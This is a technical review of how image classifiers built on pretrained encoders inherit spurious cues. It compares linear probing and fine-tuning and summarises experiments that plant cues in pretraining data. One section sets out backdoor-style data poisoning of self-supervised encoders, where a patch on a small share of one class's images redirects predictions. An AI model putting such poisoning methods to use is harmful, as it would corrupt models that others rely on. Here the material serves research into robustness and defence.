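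*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) argues that a linear probe inherits all the prediction errors caused by directions missing from the frozen features. Full fine-tuning can rotate the features towards those directions, which in the extreme case eliminates the errors. But if the new head starts with small weights, the encoder may change very little, so full fine-tuning can behave much like a linear probe.

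### Feature distortion

Changing the encoder has its own drawback, which Kumar and colleagues analyse in their paper on feature distortion. In their model, the encoder multiplies the input by a matrix B, so the classifier's score is v · Bx. As in the span argument, gradient steps change B only along the target inputs, so the features Bu stay the same for any direction u perpendicular to all of them. Fine-tuning also changes the head v, fitting it to the altered features of the target inputs. The classifier then applies this new head to unaltered features whenever an input has a component perpendicular to the target inputs.

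Suppose the encoder has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1 after pretraining, and the output layer multiplies it by a weight v. The correct output for the new task is x₁ + x₂, but only x₁ varies in the target data, while x₂ is always 0. A linear probe learns v = 1, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and b₁, and with small steps b₁² − v² stays at its initial value of 1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The fine-tuned model gives x₁ the correct weight of 1, but it gives x₂ a weight of about 0.79 because b₂ is still 1.

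The distortion grows with the size of the head the task needs. If the correct output were 5x₁ + 5x₂, fine-tuning would give x₂ a weight of 2.13 instead of 5. For a correct output of 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, the weight would be 0.0995, and the encoder would hardly change.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for regression. They assume that the pretrained features are close to ideal, that the target data leave many input directions unseen, and that the test data vary in all directions. Under mild conditions on the angles between these directions, fine-tuning's test error has a lower bound that holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Linear probing's test error becomes negligible in comparison as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. On new data like the target data, fine-tuning does better because it can repair imperfections in the features.

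The lower bound depends on how far the initial head is from the right one. This suggests training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. If the features are perfect, the probed head already fits the target data, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The proof that this two-step method works covers only that case, in which a linear probe alone would be enough.

### The same protection for useful features and cues

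Kumar and colleagues assume that the encoder's response to unseen directions is worth keeping. But if x₂ represents a yellow square instead, its correct weight is 0. The target data and the trained models stay the same, because x₂ is always 0 in the target data.

| Training method | Weight on x₂ | Error if x₂ is useful | Error if x₂ is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
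| Fine-tuning, head starts at 2 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training a linear probe before fine-tuning preserves the shortcut as fully as it would a useful feature. Ordinary fine-tuning from a small head reduces the inherited reliance on the shortcut by about a fifth, as a side effect of feature distortion, while starting with too large a head increases that reliance. The target data contain no information about x₂, so no training method can use them to distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature.

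### Results on ten distribution shifts

To test their theory on real networks, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten others with the same classes but different kinds of images. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, or trained on satellite images of North America and tested on those of Africa and Europe. The encoders included CLIP and MoCo-v2, which was trained on unlabeled images.

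On new images like the training images, average accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for probing followed by fine-tuning. On the shifted images, it was 59.3%, 66.2% and 68.9%, respectively. Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets designed to replicate the training data closely. On one of these, fine-tuning reached 92.3% accuracy and linear probing 82.7%. Fine-tuning could also beat linear probing when the encoder was older and weaker.

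Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images themselves raised fine-tuning's accuracy only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way. This supports the claim about early stopping, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On a dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but small. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced both movements by a factor of almost 20.

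Later work gives mixed support for probing before fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) adapted a shared model to individual participants' data. Probing first consistently outperformed the alternatives, and general accuracy fell more when the features changed more. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found the method generally ineffective for large vision transformers with little target data.

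In theory, too, the probed head can be a bad starting point for fine-tuning. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study an encoder that has all the features a task needs except one. A probe compensates for the missing feature by giving the existing ones the wrong weights, and fine-tuning from this head does not reach zero test error in their setting. They prove that training the head much faster than the encoder can learn the missing feature and keep the others intact. Their pretrained features are all useful, but a probe could compensate with a shortcut cue in the same way. For example, if an encoder lacks a good feature for beak shape, a probe may use the background instead.

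None of these accuracy comparisons measures reliance on a particular cue. Accuracy can drop on a shifted test set because a shortcut stops working, or because the images differ from the training images in other ways.

### How initialisation decides between reuse and refinement

The span argument explains what happens to directions that the target data lack. For cues that do vary in the target data, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out which features a fine-tuned model prefers. They use diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own path to the output with one weight in each of two layers. The effect of a coordinate is the product of its two weights. (The full model has a positive and a negative copy of each path.)

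Pretraining leaves large first-layer weights on the coordinates it used. The researchers then reset the second layer and fine-tune both layers until the network fits the target data. Since many combinations of coordinates would fit, the question is which one training selects. They prove that it minimises a sum of penalties, one for each coordinate. Let β be a coordinate's effect after fine-tuning and p its effect after pretraining. In one limiting case the penalty is

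β²/|p|.

This resembles the smaller penalty that a linear probe places on using high-variance directions. Suppose a core feature has p = 1, a cue has p = 4, and the two always agree in the target data. Their effects must add up to 1, and the sum of penalties is smallest when the cue supplies 0.8 and the core feature 0.2. If both had the same p, each would supply 0.5. Pretraining has therefore increased reliance on the cue, even though fine-tuning could change every weight.

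In other limiting cases the penalty is |β| or β², and pretraining makes no difference. The |β| penalty favours solutions that use few coordinates, so training selects a small set of features for the new task. Which case applies depends on the size of the initial weights:

- If the first layer starts pretraining with large weights relative to the second, the network later reuses its pretrained features with little change.
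- If the first layer starts relatively small, fine-tuning refines the features more and depends less on pretraining.
- If all weights start very large, or the new head does, fine-tuning ignores what pretraining learned.

A network's bias toward pretrained features and its bias toward using few features cannot both be at their strongest. Suppose the penalty scales as |β|^a in β and as |p|^b in p. Anguita and colleagues show that a lies between 1 and 2, b lies between −1 and 0, and a + b is at least 1. Full dependence on pretraining means b = −1, so a must be 2. Between the extremes, a network can have some of each bias, which often works best when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features.

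They tested these ideas with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They pretrained the network on 98 classes and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this over fifty random splits. Giving the early layers relatively small initial weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and making all the initial weights larger reduced it. Smaller initial weights in the new head helped at intermediate amounts of target data. Fine-tuning also compressed the features into fewer dimensions that overlapped with the pretrained ones, as the theory predicts for the intermediate case. But they did not control which features the classes shared, and they included no spurious cue. The experiment therefore supports the account of initialisation but does not test what it implies for shortcuts.

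Their theory also resets the model's output to zero before fine-tuning, which removes reliance on any cue that is absent from the target data. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the pretrained output. In the limit they study, the penalty is |β| for a coordinate that pretraining did not use and zero for one that it did use, as long as that coordinate's effect keeps the same sign. If a new core feature and an inherited cue always agree, the solution with the lowest penalty puts all the weight on the cue.

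Their main theorem is more encouraging, because it assumes that the input coordinates vary independently. With enough data, a strong enough signal and a suitable stopping rule, fine-tuning finds every relevant coordinate, and the only irrelevant ones it may still use are inherited from pretraining. Because it can freely reuse inherited coordinates, fine-tuning also needs less data. Suppose s of the d coordinates are relevant, and pretraining found all but m of them, with the correct signs and no irrelevant coordinates. Then about s + m log d noiseless examples are enough.

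### Three training methods on the same encoder

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) compared the methods on a dataset with a known cue. Each image has a photograph of an object in one half and a handwritten digit in the other. The object determines the label, and the digit matches that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to use simple features, such as the digit, even when more complex ones would work better.

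All the pretrained classifiers started from the same MoCo-v2 encoder. The objects in the test images came from a different collection of photographs. The table gives per cent accuracy first with digits that match the objects, then with random digits.

| Training method | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.6 → 79.1 | 93.9 → 78.6 | 95.1 → 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.1 → 60.2 | 99.3 → 36.3 | 97.9 → 27.0 |
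| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 97.9 → 84.2 | 94.8 → 78.1 | 95.9 → 75.5 |
| Training from scratch | 91.2 → 18.2 | 96.0 → 12.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 |

Fine-tuning made the classifier depend much more on the digit than linear probing did. The fine-tuned classifier's result for random digits at a 99% match is uncertain, because the paper gives 36.3% in one place and 55.2% in a chart. Even the higher figure is far below the linear probe's 78.6%.

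Fine-tuning amplified a cue in the target data, and there is no sign that the shortcut came from pretraining. When the digits were random, the network trained from scratch scored close to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. The other classifiers mainly inherited an ability to recognise objects, which protected them from the shortcut, but fine-tuning removed much of that protection.

When the digit matched the object class in 95% of training images, training a linear probe before fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on images with random digits. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that moderate changes to the encoder can reduce simplicity bias. But randomising the digits lowered this method's accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 12.5 for the linear probe alone. The method seems to recognise the objects better while relying on the digit about as much.

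They note that if the probe already fits the training data by using the cue, little error is left to drive any correction during fine-tuning. They therefore tried making the probe's task harder, for example by perturbing the features or by averaging several probes that each used only some of them. At a 100% match, averaging raised accuracy on random digits from 75.5% to 82.4%. On ordinary image datasets, the improvements were small and no method was best on every measure. These measures included resistance to image corruption and the reliability of the classifier's confidence.

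### When fine-tuning damages core features

Fine-tuning can also make it harder for any later head to use the core features. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, explain this with a two-layer linear network whose core feature and cue both predict the label imperfectly. Let η_core and η_cue be the standard deviations of the noise in these two relationships. With unlimited training data, the best fit gives the core feature a share of

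η_cue² / (η_core² + η_cue²).

The core feature gets 0.8 of the weight if the cue is twice as noisy as the core feature, and 0.2 if the core feature is twice as noisy as the cue. The encoder learns a mixture of the two in these proportions, so a new head that scales up a weak core feature also scales up the cue's part of the mixture. Training a new head on data without the correlation provably comes close to the best possible error when the core feature's noise, η_core, is much smaller than the cue's, η_cue. When η_core is much larger, the error can be many times the best possible.

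They tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, mislabeling some birds to add noise to the core feature. They fine-tuned the network on the biased data, then fitted a new head on data with equal numbers of water and land backgrounds. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of head on features from the original encoder.

Fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 93.2% to 95.0% with no wrong labels, but lowered it from 93.1% to 87.6% when 10% of labels were wrong. It already lowered accuracy at 6% wrong labels, just above the 5% of training images with misleading backgrounds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, wrong labels reduced the benefit of fine-tuning from 2.5 points to 0.5.

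Freezing part of the features prevented most of the damage. Ye and colleagues froze the directions in which the pretrained features varied most, which they could identify without labels. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the encoder to supply the remaining features. With half the features frozen, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.8% when no labels were wrong and 93.1% when 10% were. As in the toy example, freezing protects whatever the encoder already contains. It works here because the pretrained features include good information about birds and the new head is trained on balanced data, which allows it to select that information.

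### Where fine-tuning puts the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tried to find which layers are responsible for a shortcut. They fine-tuned one network on unbiased data and another on biased data, and also trained hybrids that combined early layers from one with later layers trained on the other kind of data. All tests used unbiased data. They define two quantities:

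- Encoding is how much the error falls when the early layers of the biased network learn from unbiased data instead, while the later layers still learn from biased data.
- Forgetting is how much error remains when the early layers learn from biased data and the later layers from unbiased data, compared with a network trained entirely on unbiased data.

A ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% on a version of Waterbirds after unbiased training and 18.2% after biased training. The layers before the linear head accounted for almost all of the encoding of the cue. The head accounted for 67% of the forgetting of core features, and the last block of layers before it for another 29%. Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise such results by saying that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deep layers mostly forget core features.

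"Shallow" needs some qualification, because over 60% of the encoding on Waterbirds came from the last two blocks before the head. The type of cue and the architecture explained more than four fifths of the variation in where encoding occurred. In a small vision transformer, about 80% of the encoding of a watermark happened in the first two blocks after the input layer. For gender in CelebA, about 60% happened in the last block before the head.

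One hybrid that is particularly relevant to linear probes combined an encoder trained on unbiased data with a head trained on biased Waterbirds data. Less than 1% of the added error remained, so a linear head trained on strongly biased data hardly used the background when the features separated the birds well. But this encoder had been trained on unbiased pictures of the same birds, so a probe on an ordinary pretrained encoder may not be as safe.

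The measurements also helped predict which blocks to freeze or train at a different learning rate to reduce reliance on the shortcut. The best choice depended on the dataset and architecture, so there is probably no layer that people should always freeze.

However, looking for the cue inside a fine-tuned network can be misleading. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an attention head, a component that determines how much information a transformer takes from each part of an image. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, this head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123. They argue that training did not suppress the response because the text remained useful for predicting disease.

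But disabling the head in an X-ray classifier changed 4.9% of predictions on the affected images and 5.2% on the others. Disabling two more heads along with it changed 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network also carry the information about the text. The results would look the same if the classifier did not use the text at all.

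## Experiments that plant a spurious cue in the pretraining data

The clearest evidence that classifiers inherit shortcuts comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately give an encoder a shortcut. They add a cue, such as a small coloured square, to some of the images in one class of a pretraining dataset. They train one encoder on the altered dataset and an otherwise identical one on the original, then adapt both to the same new task and compare how the two classifiers respond to the cue.

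The technique of planting a cue in training data comes from security research. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger pattern to random training images and gives them all the same label, so that a model trained on them outputs that label whenever the trigger appears. To study shortcuts, researchers can instead add the cue to images that already have one chosen label. The labels then stay correct, as they do when a watermark happens to be common in one class.

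### A yellow square on dogs

ImageNet contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, 118 of which are dogs. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to a share of the dog photographs, for example 10%, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict the usual classes. They then adapted the network to other datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images, with subjects such as flowers, aircraft, cars and food. None of these training images had the square.

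The flip rate is the share of correct predictions that the square turns into errors. With frozen features, it was consistently higher for the encoder trained on the altered ImageNet than for the one trained on the original, across a range of target datasets with five training runs for each.

Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Salman and colleagues plot the flip rates without printing their values, so the paper is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. They also repeated the experiment with several other architectures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With frozen features, the square's effect always transferred. With full fine-tuning, the effect was weaker in every other architecture than in ResNet-18. Since the main experiments all use ResNet-18, they may overstate how much of a planted cue survives full fine-tuning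 in general.

Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let the network update its batch normalisation statistics, the running averages it uses to rescale its internal signals. The features of a given photograph could therefore shift slightly during training. This applied equally to both encoders, so it does not explain the gap.

They also varied how many of the dogs had a square. The original ImageNet classifier became more sensitive to the square as more dogs had it. After transfer, the square affected the new classifiers even when only a small fraction of the dogs had it, and a larger fraction did not reliably increase the effect.

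They also balanced the target data by adding squares to training images at random. Full fine-tuning on these data removed the inherited reliance on the square, but a linear head on frozen features still partly relied on it.

### People, dogs, age and gender

A yellow square is an artificial cue, so Salman and colleagues ran two similar experiments with natural cues. They introduced these cues by choosing which pictures to put in the source data, without adding anything to the pictures.

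In one experiment, researchers trained two networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In the first network's biased data, dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. The second network's data contained no people. The researchers then trained both networks further on 485 new cat photographs and 485 new dog photographs, all without people. The classifiers built from the first network remained highly sensitive to people, whether its features were frozen or the whole network was fine-tuned.

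Even the network pretrained on images without people was slightly more likely to predict "dog" when a person was in the picture. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in these scenes caused this. Without this network as a comparison, they would have attributed the whole effect to the planted correlation.

The other experiment used CelebA, the set of celebrity portraits, to train classifiers that tell old faces from young ones. Gender was the cue:

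| Training data | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Unbiased source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, only women | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Gender does not predict age in any of the three target datasets. But classifiers from the biased source relied more on gender than those from the unbiased source on all three datasets and with both training methods. Varying the share of women changed how errors were split between men and women, but classifiers from the biased source still relied more on gender.

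So full fine-tuning on balanced data corrected the reliance on the square but not on gender. There are several possible reasons, which the experiment does not separate. The source and target tasks were the same in the CelebA experiment, so the pretrained network may already have fitted most of the target faces, leaving few errors to drive a correction. Training was also short, at about 200 steps (20 passes through 10,000 faces in batches of 1,024). Finally, gender affects much of a face, including features that also change with age, while the square occupies one small area. Wang and Russakovsky have since argued that well-chosen fine-tuning data can overwrite an inherited bias.

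### Patterns that ImageNet models already respond to

In both of these experiments, the researchers had made the correlation stronger than in the original collection. To test whether ordinary ImageNet pretraining has similar effects, Salman and colleagues looked for visual patterns that are associated with one ImageNet class and are easy to paste onto other pictures. They chose a yellow circle (associated with tennis balls), a chain-like mesh (associated with chain-link fences) and a hat. Pasting each pattern onto ImageNet photographs shifted a standard classifier's predictions towards the expected class.

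They then pasted the patterns onto test images from CIFAR-10, which has no class for tennis balls, fences or hats. Classifiers that started from ImageNet weights predicted some of the ten classes far more often than others, whether the encoder was frozen or fully fine-tuned. Classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 spread their predictions almost evenly. The mesh also skewed the predictions of ImageNet-based classifiers for birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the circle did so for aircraft, birds, scenes and the CIFAR-100 classes.

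A yellow circle is a useful feature for recognising tennis balls, and it becomes spurious only when someone reuses the encoder for a task without tennis balls. An encoder can therefore pass on a shortcut that was a valid feature in its pretraining task, and removing spurious correlations from the pretraining data would not prevent this.

This comparison is weaker than those in the planting experiments because a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 may respond less to any unfamiliar mesh or circle. A closer control would be an encoder pretrained on ImageNet without the tennis balls. If its classifiers gave nearly even predictions when the circle appeared, the tennis balls would be the cause of the uneven predictions from the original encoder's classifiers.

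### Camera and compression settings

Saving a photograph as a JPEG, resizing it, or taking it with a particular camera leaves almost invisible traces in the pixels that can act as cues. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted correlations of varying strength between such traces and the content of images.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, which combined 11 levels of compression quality with two ways of storing colour. They then recompressed every image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0%, the setting carries no information about the class. At p = 100%, it narrows the 1,000 classes down to about 45. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

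To find out whether a network encoded the settings, they trained a linear classifier to identify them from its frozen features. To measure the effect on recognition, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image according to the most similar training images. They ran it on two arrangements of the data:

- The test image and the training images of its own class have the same setting, and all other training images have a different one.
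- The test image has the same setting as the training images of all the other classes, and those of its own class have a different one.

The difference in accuracy between the two arrangements, called distraction, is zero if the settings do not affect which images count as similar.

Both measures rose as the planted correlation became stronger. At p = 0, the linear classifier identified JPEG settings with near-chance accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell noticeably only when the correlation was strong. When the researchers recompressed the test images the same way as the training images, accuracy rose with p instead. A test set drawn from the same biased source would therefore have made the worst encoders look like the best. Two vision transformers gave similar results, as did an experiment that planted resizing factors instead of JPEG settings.

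In a variant, the researchers tied every image in some classes to one setting and assigned settings at random in the other classes. This seemed to increase sensitivity more than tying some of the images in every class.

For image-text pretraining, they used photographs with camera data from LAION, a web collection of captioned images. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three subsets of 6.4 million images. The first was a random sample. For the second, they kept only images on the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, which strengthened the link between camera settings and content. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which weakened the link. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.396 in the strengthened subset, 0.255 in the random one and 0.166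 in the weakened one.

They then trained a network on each subset using CLIP's training method. To measure distraction, they took pairs of photographs of the same thing from different types of camera and used one photograph to search for the other. They compared how often the search succeeded when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query and when they came from a different type. Training on the strengthened subset consistently produced the most distraction, and training on the weakened subset tended to produce the least. Recognition of ordinary ImageNet classes was best after training on the weakened subset and worst after training on the strengthened one. There was no such clear pattern in how well a linear classifier could identify the camera settings.

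Because the researchers selected photographs instead of altering them, the three subsets also differ in content. For example, keeping only the common topics for each camera setting could make the pictures less varied, which might reduce accuracy by itself. The JPEG experiment avoids this problem because its datasets contain the same photographs.

### How sensitivity spreads to other cues

When Stojnić and colleagues correlated JPEG settings with class in the pretraining data, the features also became more informative about resizing, camera brand and aperture, which the researchers had not correlated with class. This is probably because the encoder learned to use fine pixel-level detail in general.

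Measurements inside the network support this. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying JPEG settings rose up to the third of five blocks and then fell. With a strong planted correlation, accuracy kept rising to the end of the network. Accuracy at identifying resizing followed the same pattern, even though the researchers had planted only JPEG settings. The difference in the last block matters for anyone who builds on frozen features, because a linear probe uses that block's output.

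Reducing a network's sensitivity to one cue also reduced its sensitivity to others. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to a network trained on the original ImageNet and trained this layer to hide JPEG settings from a classifier built to detect them. Distraction fell from 2.7 to 0.8 points for JPEG settings, from 4.2 to 2.3 for resizing, and from 3.5 to 2.3 for camera type. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.2%. Stronger data augmentation during pretraining, which trains the network on blurred, recoloured and grey versions of each image, reduced distraction by similar amounts.

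Correlations may not explain all of this sensitivity. Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on computer-generated images of the ImageNet classes, which they had compressed with a single high-quality JPEG setting, so compression should not have been linked to class. But the network had a distraction of 2.0 for JPEG settings and 6.1 for resizing, comparable to training on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training data. Alternatively, networks may become somewhat sensitive to compression without any correlation, unless training discourages it. The p = 0 dataset did discourage it by showing every class under all 22 settings, which may be why the network trained on it could hardly detect them.

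Stojnić and colleagues also compared released encoders trained on the standard ImageNet (ImageNet-1k) with others trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The association between JPEG settings and classes (Cramér's V) is 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. In all four architectures they examined, the encoders trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more metadata and had higher distraction.

This agrees with the planting results, but it is much weaker evidence because ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images and more than twenty times as many classes as ImageNet-1k, and the training recipes differed slightly. The association is also partly an artefact of the number of classes. Even if settings and classes were unrelated, an uncorrected V would be roughly the square root of the ratio of classes to images, which is about 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. Removing this chance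 component leaves about 0.038 and 0.054, so the order stays the same but the gap is small.

### Pretraining without class labels

An encoder can also learn a planted cue without seeing class labels. Many self-supervised methods make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and train the encoder to give both copies similar features. If both copies contain the same distinctive patch, the patch makes them easy to match.

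Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They pasted a coloured patch onto half of the images in one target class, such as Rottweilers. These were about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. After pretraining, they fitted a linear classifier on 1% of the labelled images, without patches. Then they pasted the patch onto all the test images and counted how many from the other 99 classes the classifier assigned to the target class. The table gives the average number of these errors, out of a possible 4,950, over ten pairs of target class and patch.

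| Pretraining method | Errors with an ordinary encoder | Errors after planting |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 |

The first three methods train the encoder to match altered copies of an image. Jigsaw instead trains it to work out the arrangement of an image's shuffled pieces, and RotNet trains it to detect how far an image has been rotated. The planted patch had little effect on either method, but their classifiers were right on only about 20% of unaltered images, compared with 50% to 62% for the other three.

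Training the classifier on 10% of the labelled images instead of 1% raised the average number of errors to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF. The extra images had no patches, so they could not correct the response to the patch. They did help the classifier use the encoder's features more effectively, possibly including the features that the patch affects.

The effect depended on the patch appearing in both copies of an image. When Saha and colleagues put it in only one of the two, the average for MoCo v2 fell from 461 errors to 52. They think the encoder learns to detect the patch because it looks the same in both copies, and associates it with the target class because it appears only in that class's images.

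The association also extended to similar classes. On the full ImageNet, with a patch on every Rottweiler, the five classes that received the most false predictions were all dog breeds. The patch therefore seems to move an image's features towards dogs in general, which helps explain how a cue can influence a new task with different class names.

Saha and colleagues also tried a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Linear probes on this encoder had performed poorly with so few labels, so the researchers fine-tuned the whole network instead. Errors rose only from 13 to 82, but the smaller effect could come from the pretraining method or from the fine-tuning.

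In self-supervised learning, a cue can do harm without correlating with any class. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) pretrained encoders with SimCLR, which matches two altered copies of each photograph. They pasted the same handwritten digit onto both copies of each ImageNet photograph and varied how many different digit images they used. When they used more digit images, linear probes recognised digits better and objects much worse. The change hardly affected ordinary supervised training on the same pictures.

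A more extreme case used pairs of digits on a blank canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide. When the other was also 20 pixels wide, a linear probe on SimCLR features identified either with 98.7% accuracy. When the other was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the small digit fell to 20.3%, barely above the 16.5% for an untrained network. With supervised pretraining, it was still 99.0%. These experiments measure what the features contain, not whether a classifier relies on the cue. But if an encoder has lost the core features, a linear head has little besides the cue to use.

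Models trained on image-text pairs can also come to rely on a planted cue. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave each photograph a unique number. They pasted the number onto the image as handwritten digits and added it to the end of each caption. They trained a small model from scratch on these data and fine-tuned an existing CLIP model on them. Both models then matched images to captions perfectly when the numbers were present. Without the numbers, the small model's score dropped to zero, and CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning. Adding numbers only to the images or only to the captions did not harm CLIP, because the numbers then could not help with matching.

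When Bleeker and colleagues assigned numbers to image-text pairs at random from a limited range, performance without the numbers fell further as the range grew. With a larger range, two pairs in a training batch are less likely to share a number, so the number alone identifies more of the matches. Their results show that a planted cue can displace other features during image-text training. They tested only the matching task, so the results do not show how much of the damage a classifier built on the encoders would inherit.

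### Correlation strength and the amount of transfer

Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity grows with the strength of the planted correlation, while Salman and colleagues found no such trend after transfer. The results agree on the source task, where adding squares to more dog images also made Salman and colleagues' original ImageNet classifier more sensitive. Salman and colleagues then built new classifiers for new tasks, whereas Stojnić and colleagues, in their JPEG experiment, tested the encoders on the ImageNet classes they had been trained to recognise. Stojnić and colleagues describe the effect on later tasks as an open question.

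The two experiments also varied the correlation differently. Salman and colleagues put the yellow square only on dogs, so it always indicated a dog, and they varied how many dogs had one. Cramér's V still rises with the share of dogs that have a square, from about 0.3 at 10% to 1 at 100%. In the JPEG experiment, every image had one of the settings, and p controlled how reliably the setting predicted the class.

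The results of Saha and colleagues suggest that a cue's frequency matters as well as its reliability. Their patch was as reliable as the yellow square, but its frequency made a large difference. With MoCo v2, a patch on every image in the target class led to an average of 1,683 errors, compared with 461 when half of the images had it. When 0.05% of the dataset had the patch, or about 65 images, there were hardly more errors than with an ordinary encoder. However, their linear classifiers predicted the same 100 classes that the pretraining images came from, including the one with the patch.

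This makes the change of task a plausible explanation. Let D be the change that the cue makes to the features, as before, and let v be the head's weights for one class. If the new task includes dogs, a square that moves the features towards dogs raises the dog score, and a larger D raises it further. If the task is to tell types of aircraft apart, the effect v · D depends on the weights that the head happens to give dog-related features for each aircraft class. These weights could vary so much between encoders that they hide any trend in the size of D.

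The flip rate could also hide a trend, because it stops rising once the cue is strong enough to flip every prediction it can. In the earlier example with cats and birds, the square raised the fur feature by 1.5, which flipped the prediction for every bird and no cat. Raising it by 15 would have flipped the same predictions.

The planting rates may instead have been too high. Adding a square to 10% of ImageNet's dog images alters about 15,000 images, while Saha and colleagues altered at most about 1,300 when they tied the patch to particular classes. The effect on new tasks may level off well below 15,000 altered images.

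The encoders from the JPEG experiment could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would fit a linear head on each encoder for a new task, using photographs with a single JPEG setting, and then change the setting at test time. They would record the flip rate and the average change in the classifier's scores, and take the same measurements for the original ImageNet classes. If stronger planting increases the score change on ImageNet but not on the new task, the change of task is responsible. If it increases the score change on both while the flip rate stays level, the trend exists but doesn't show up in the flip rate. For the yellow square, researchers could separate the cue's reliability from its frequency by adding squares to some images of other animals while keeping the total number of squares fixed.

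### Planted cues and natural ones

None of these experiments can show how common such cues are in released encoders, because the researchers chose each cue and its strength. Many of the planted correlations were unusually strong. Giving 20% of images the JPEG setting assigned to their class produces a Cramér's V of about 0.2, more than four times the natural value in ImageNet-1k. Accuracy on ordinary images fell clearly only when the correlation was stronger than that.

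To find spurious cues that nobody planted, researchers have to search the encoders people use. *From What to How* (2025) describes such a search in several versions of CLIP. An automatic procedure flagged internal components that contributed more than expected to confident predictions of an ImageNet class, and people then inspected the concepts behind them. They found over 220 failure cases. Only some were spurious visual correlations. Others involved text inside images, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or words with two meanings, such as "crane". The search confirms that released encoders contain naturally occurring spurious cues, but these are failures of CLIP itself rather than of classifiers built on its features.

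## How much the fine-tuning data can overwrite

People who build a classifier can rarely change their encoder's pretraining, but they can choose the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky tested the effect of that choice and conclude that fine-tuned classifiers can inherit a bias from pretraining, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data correct much of it.

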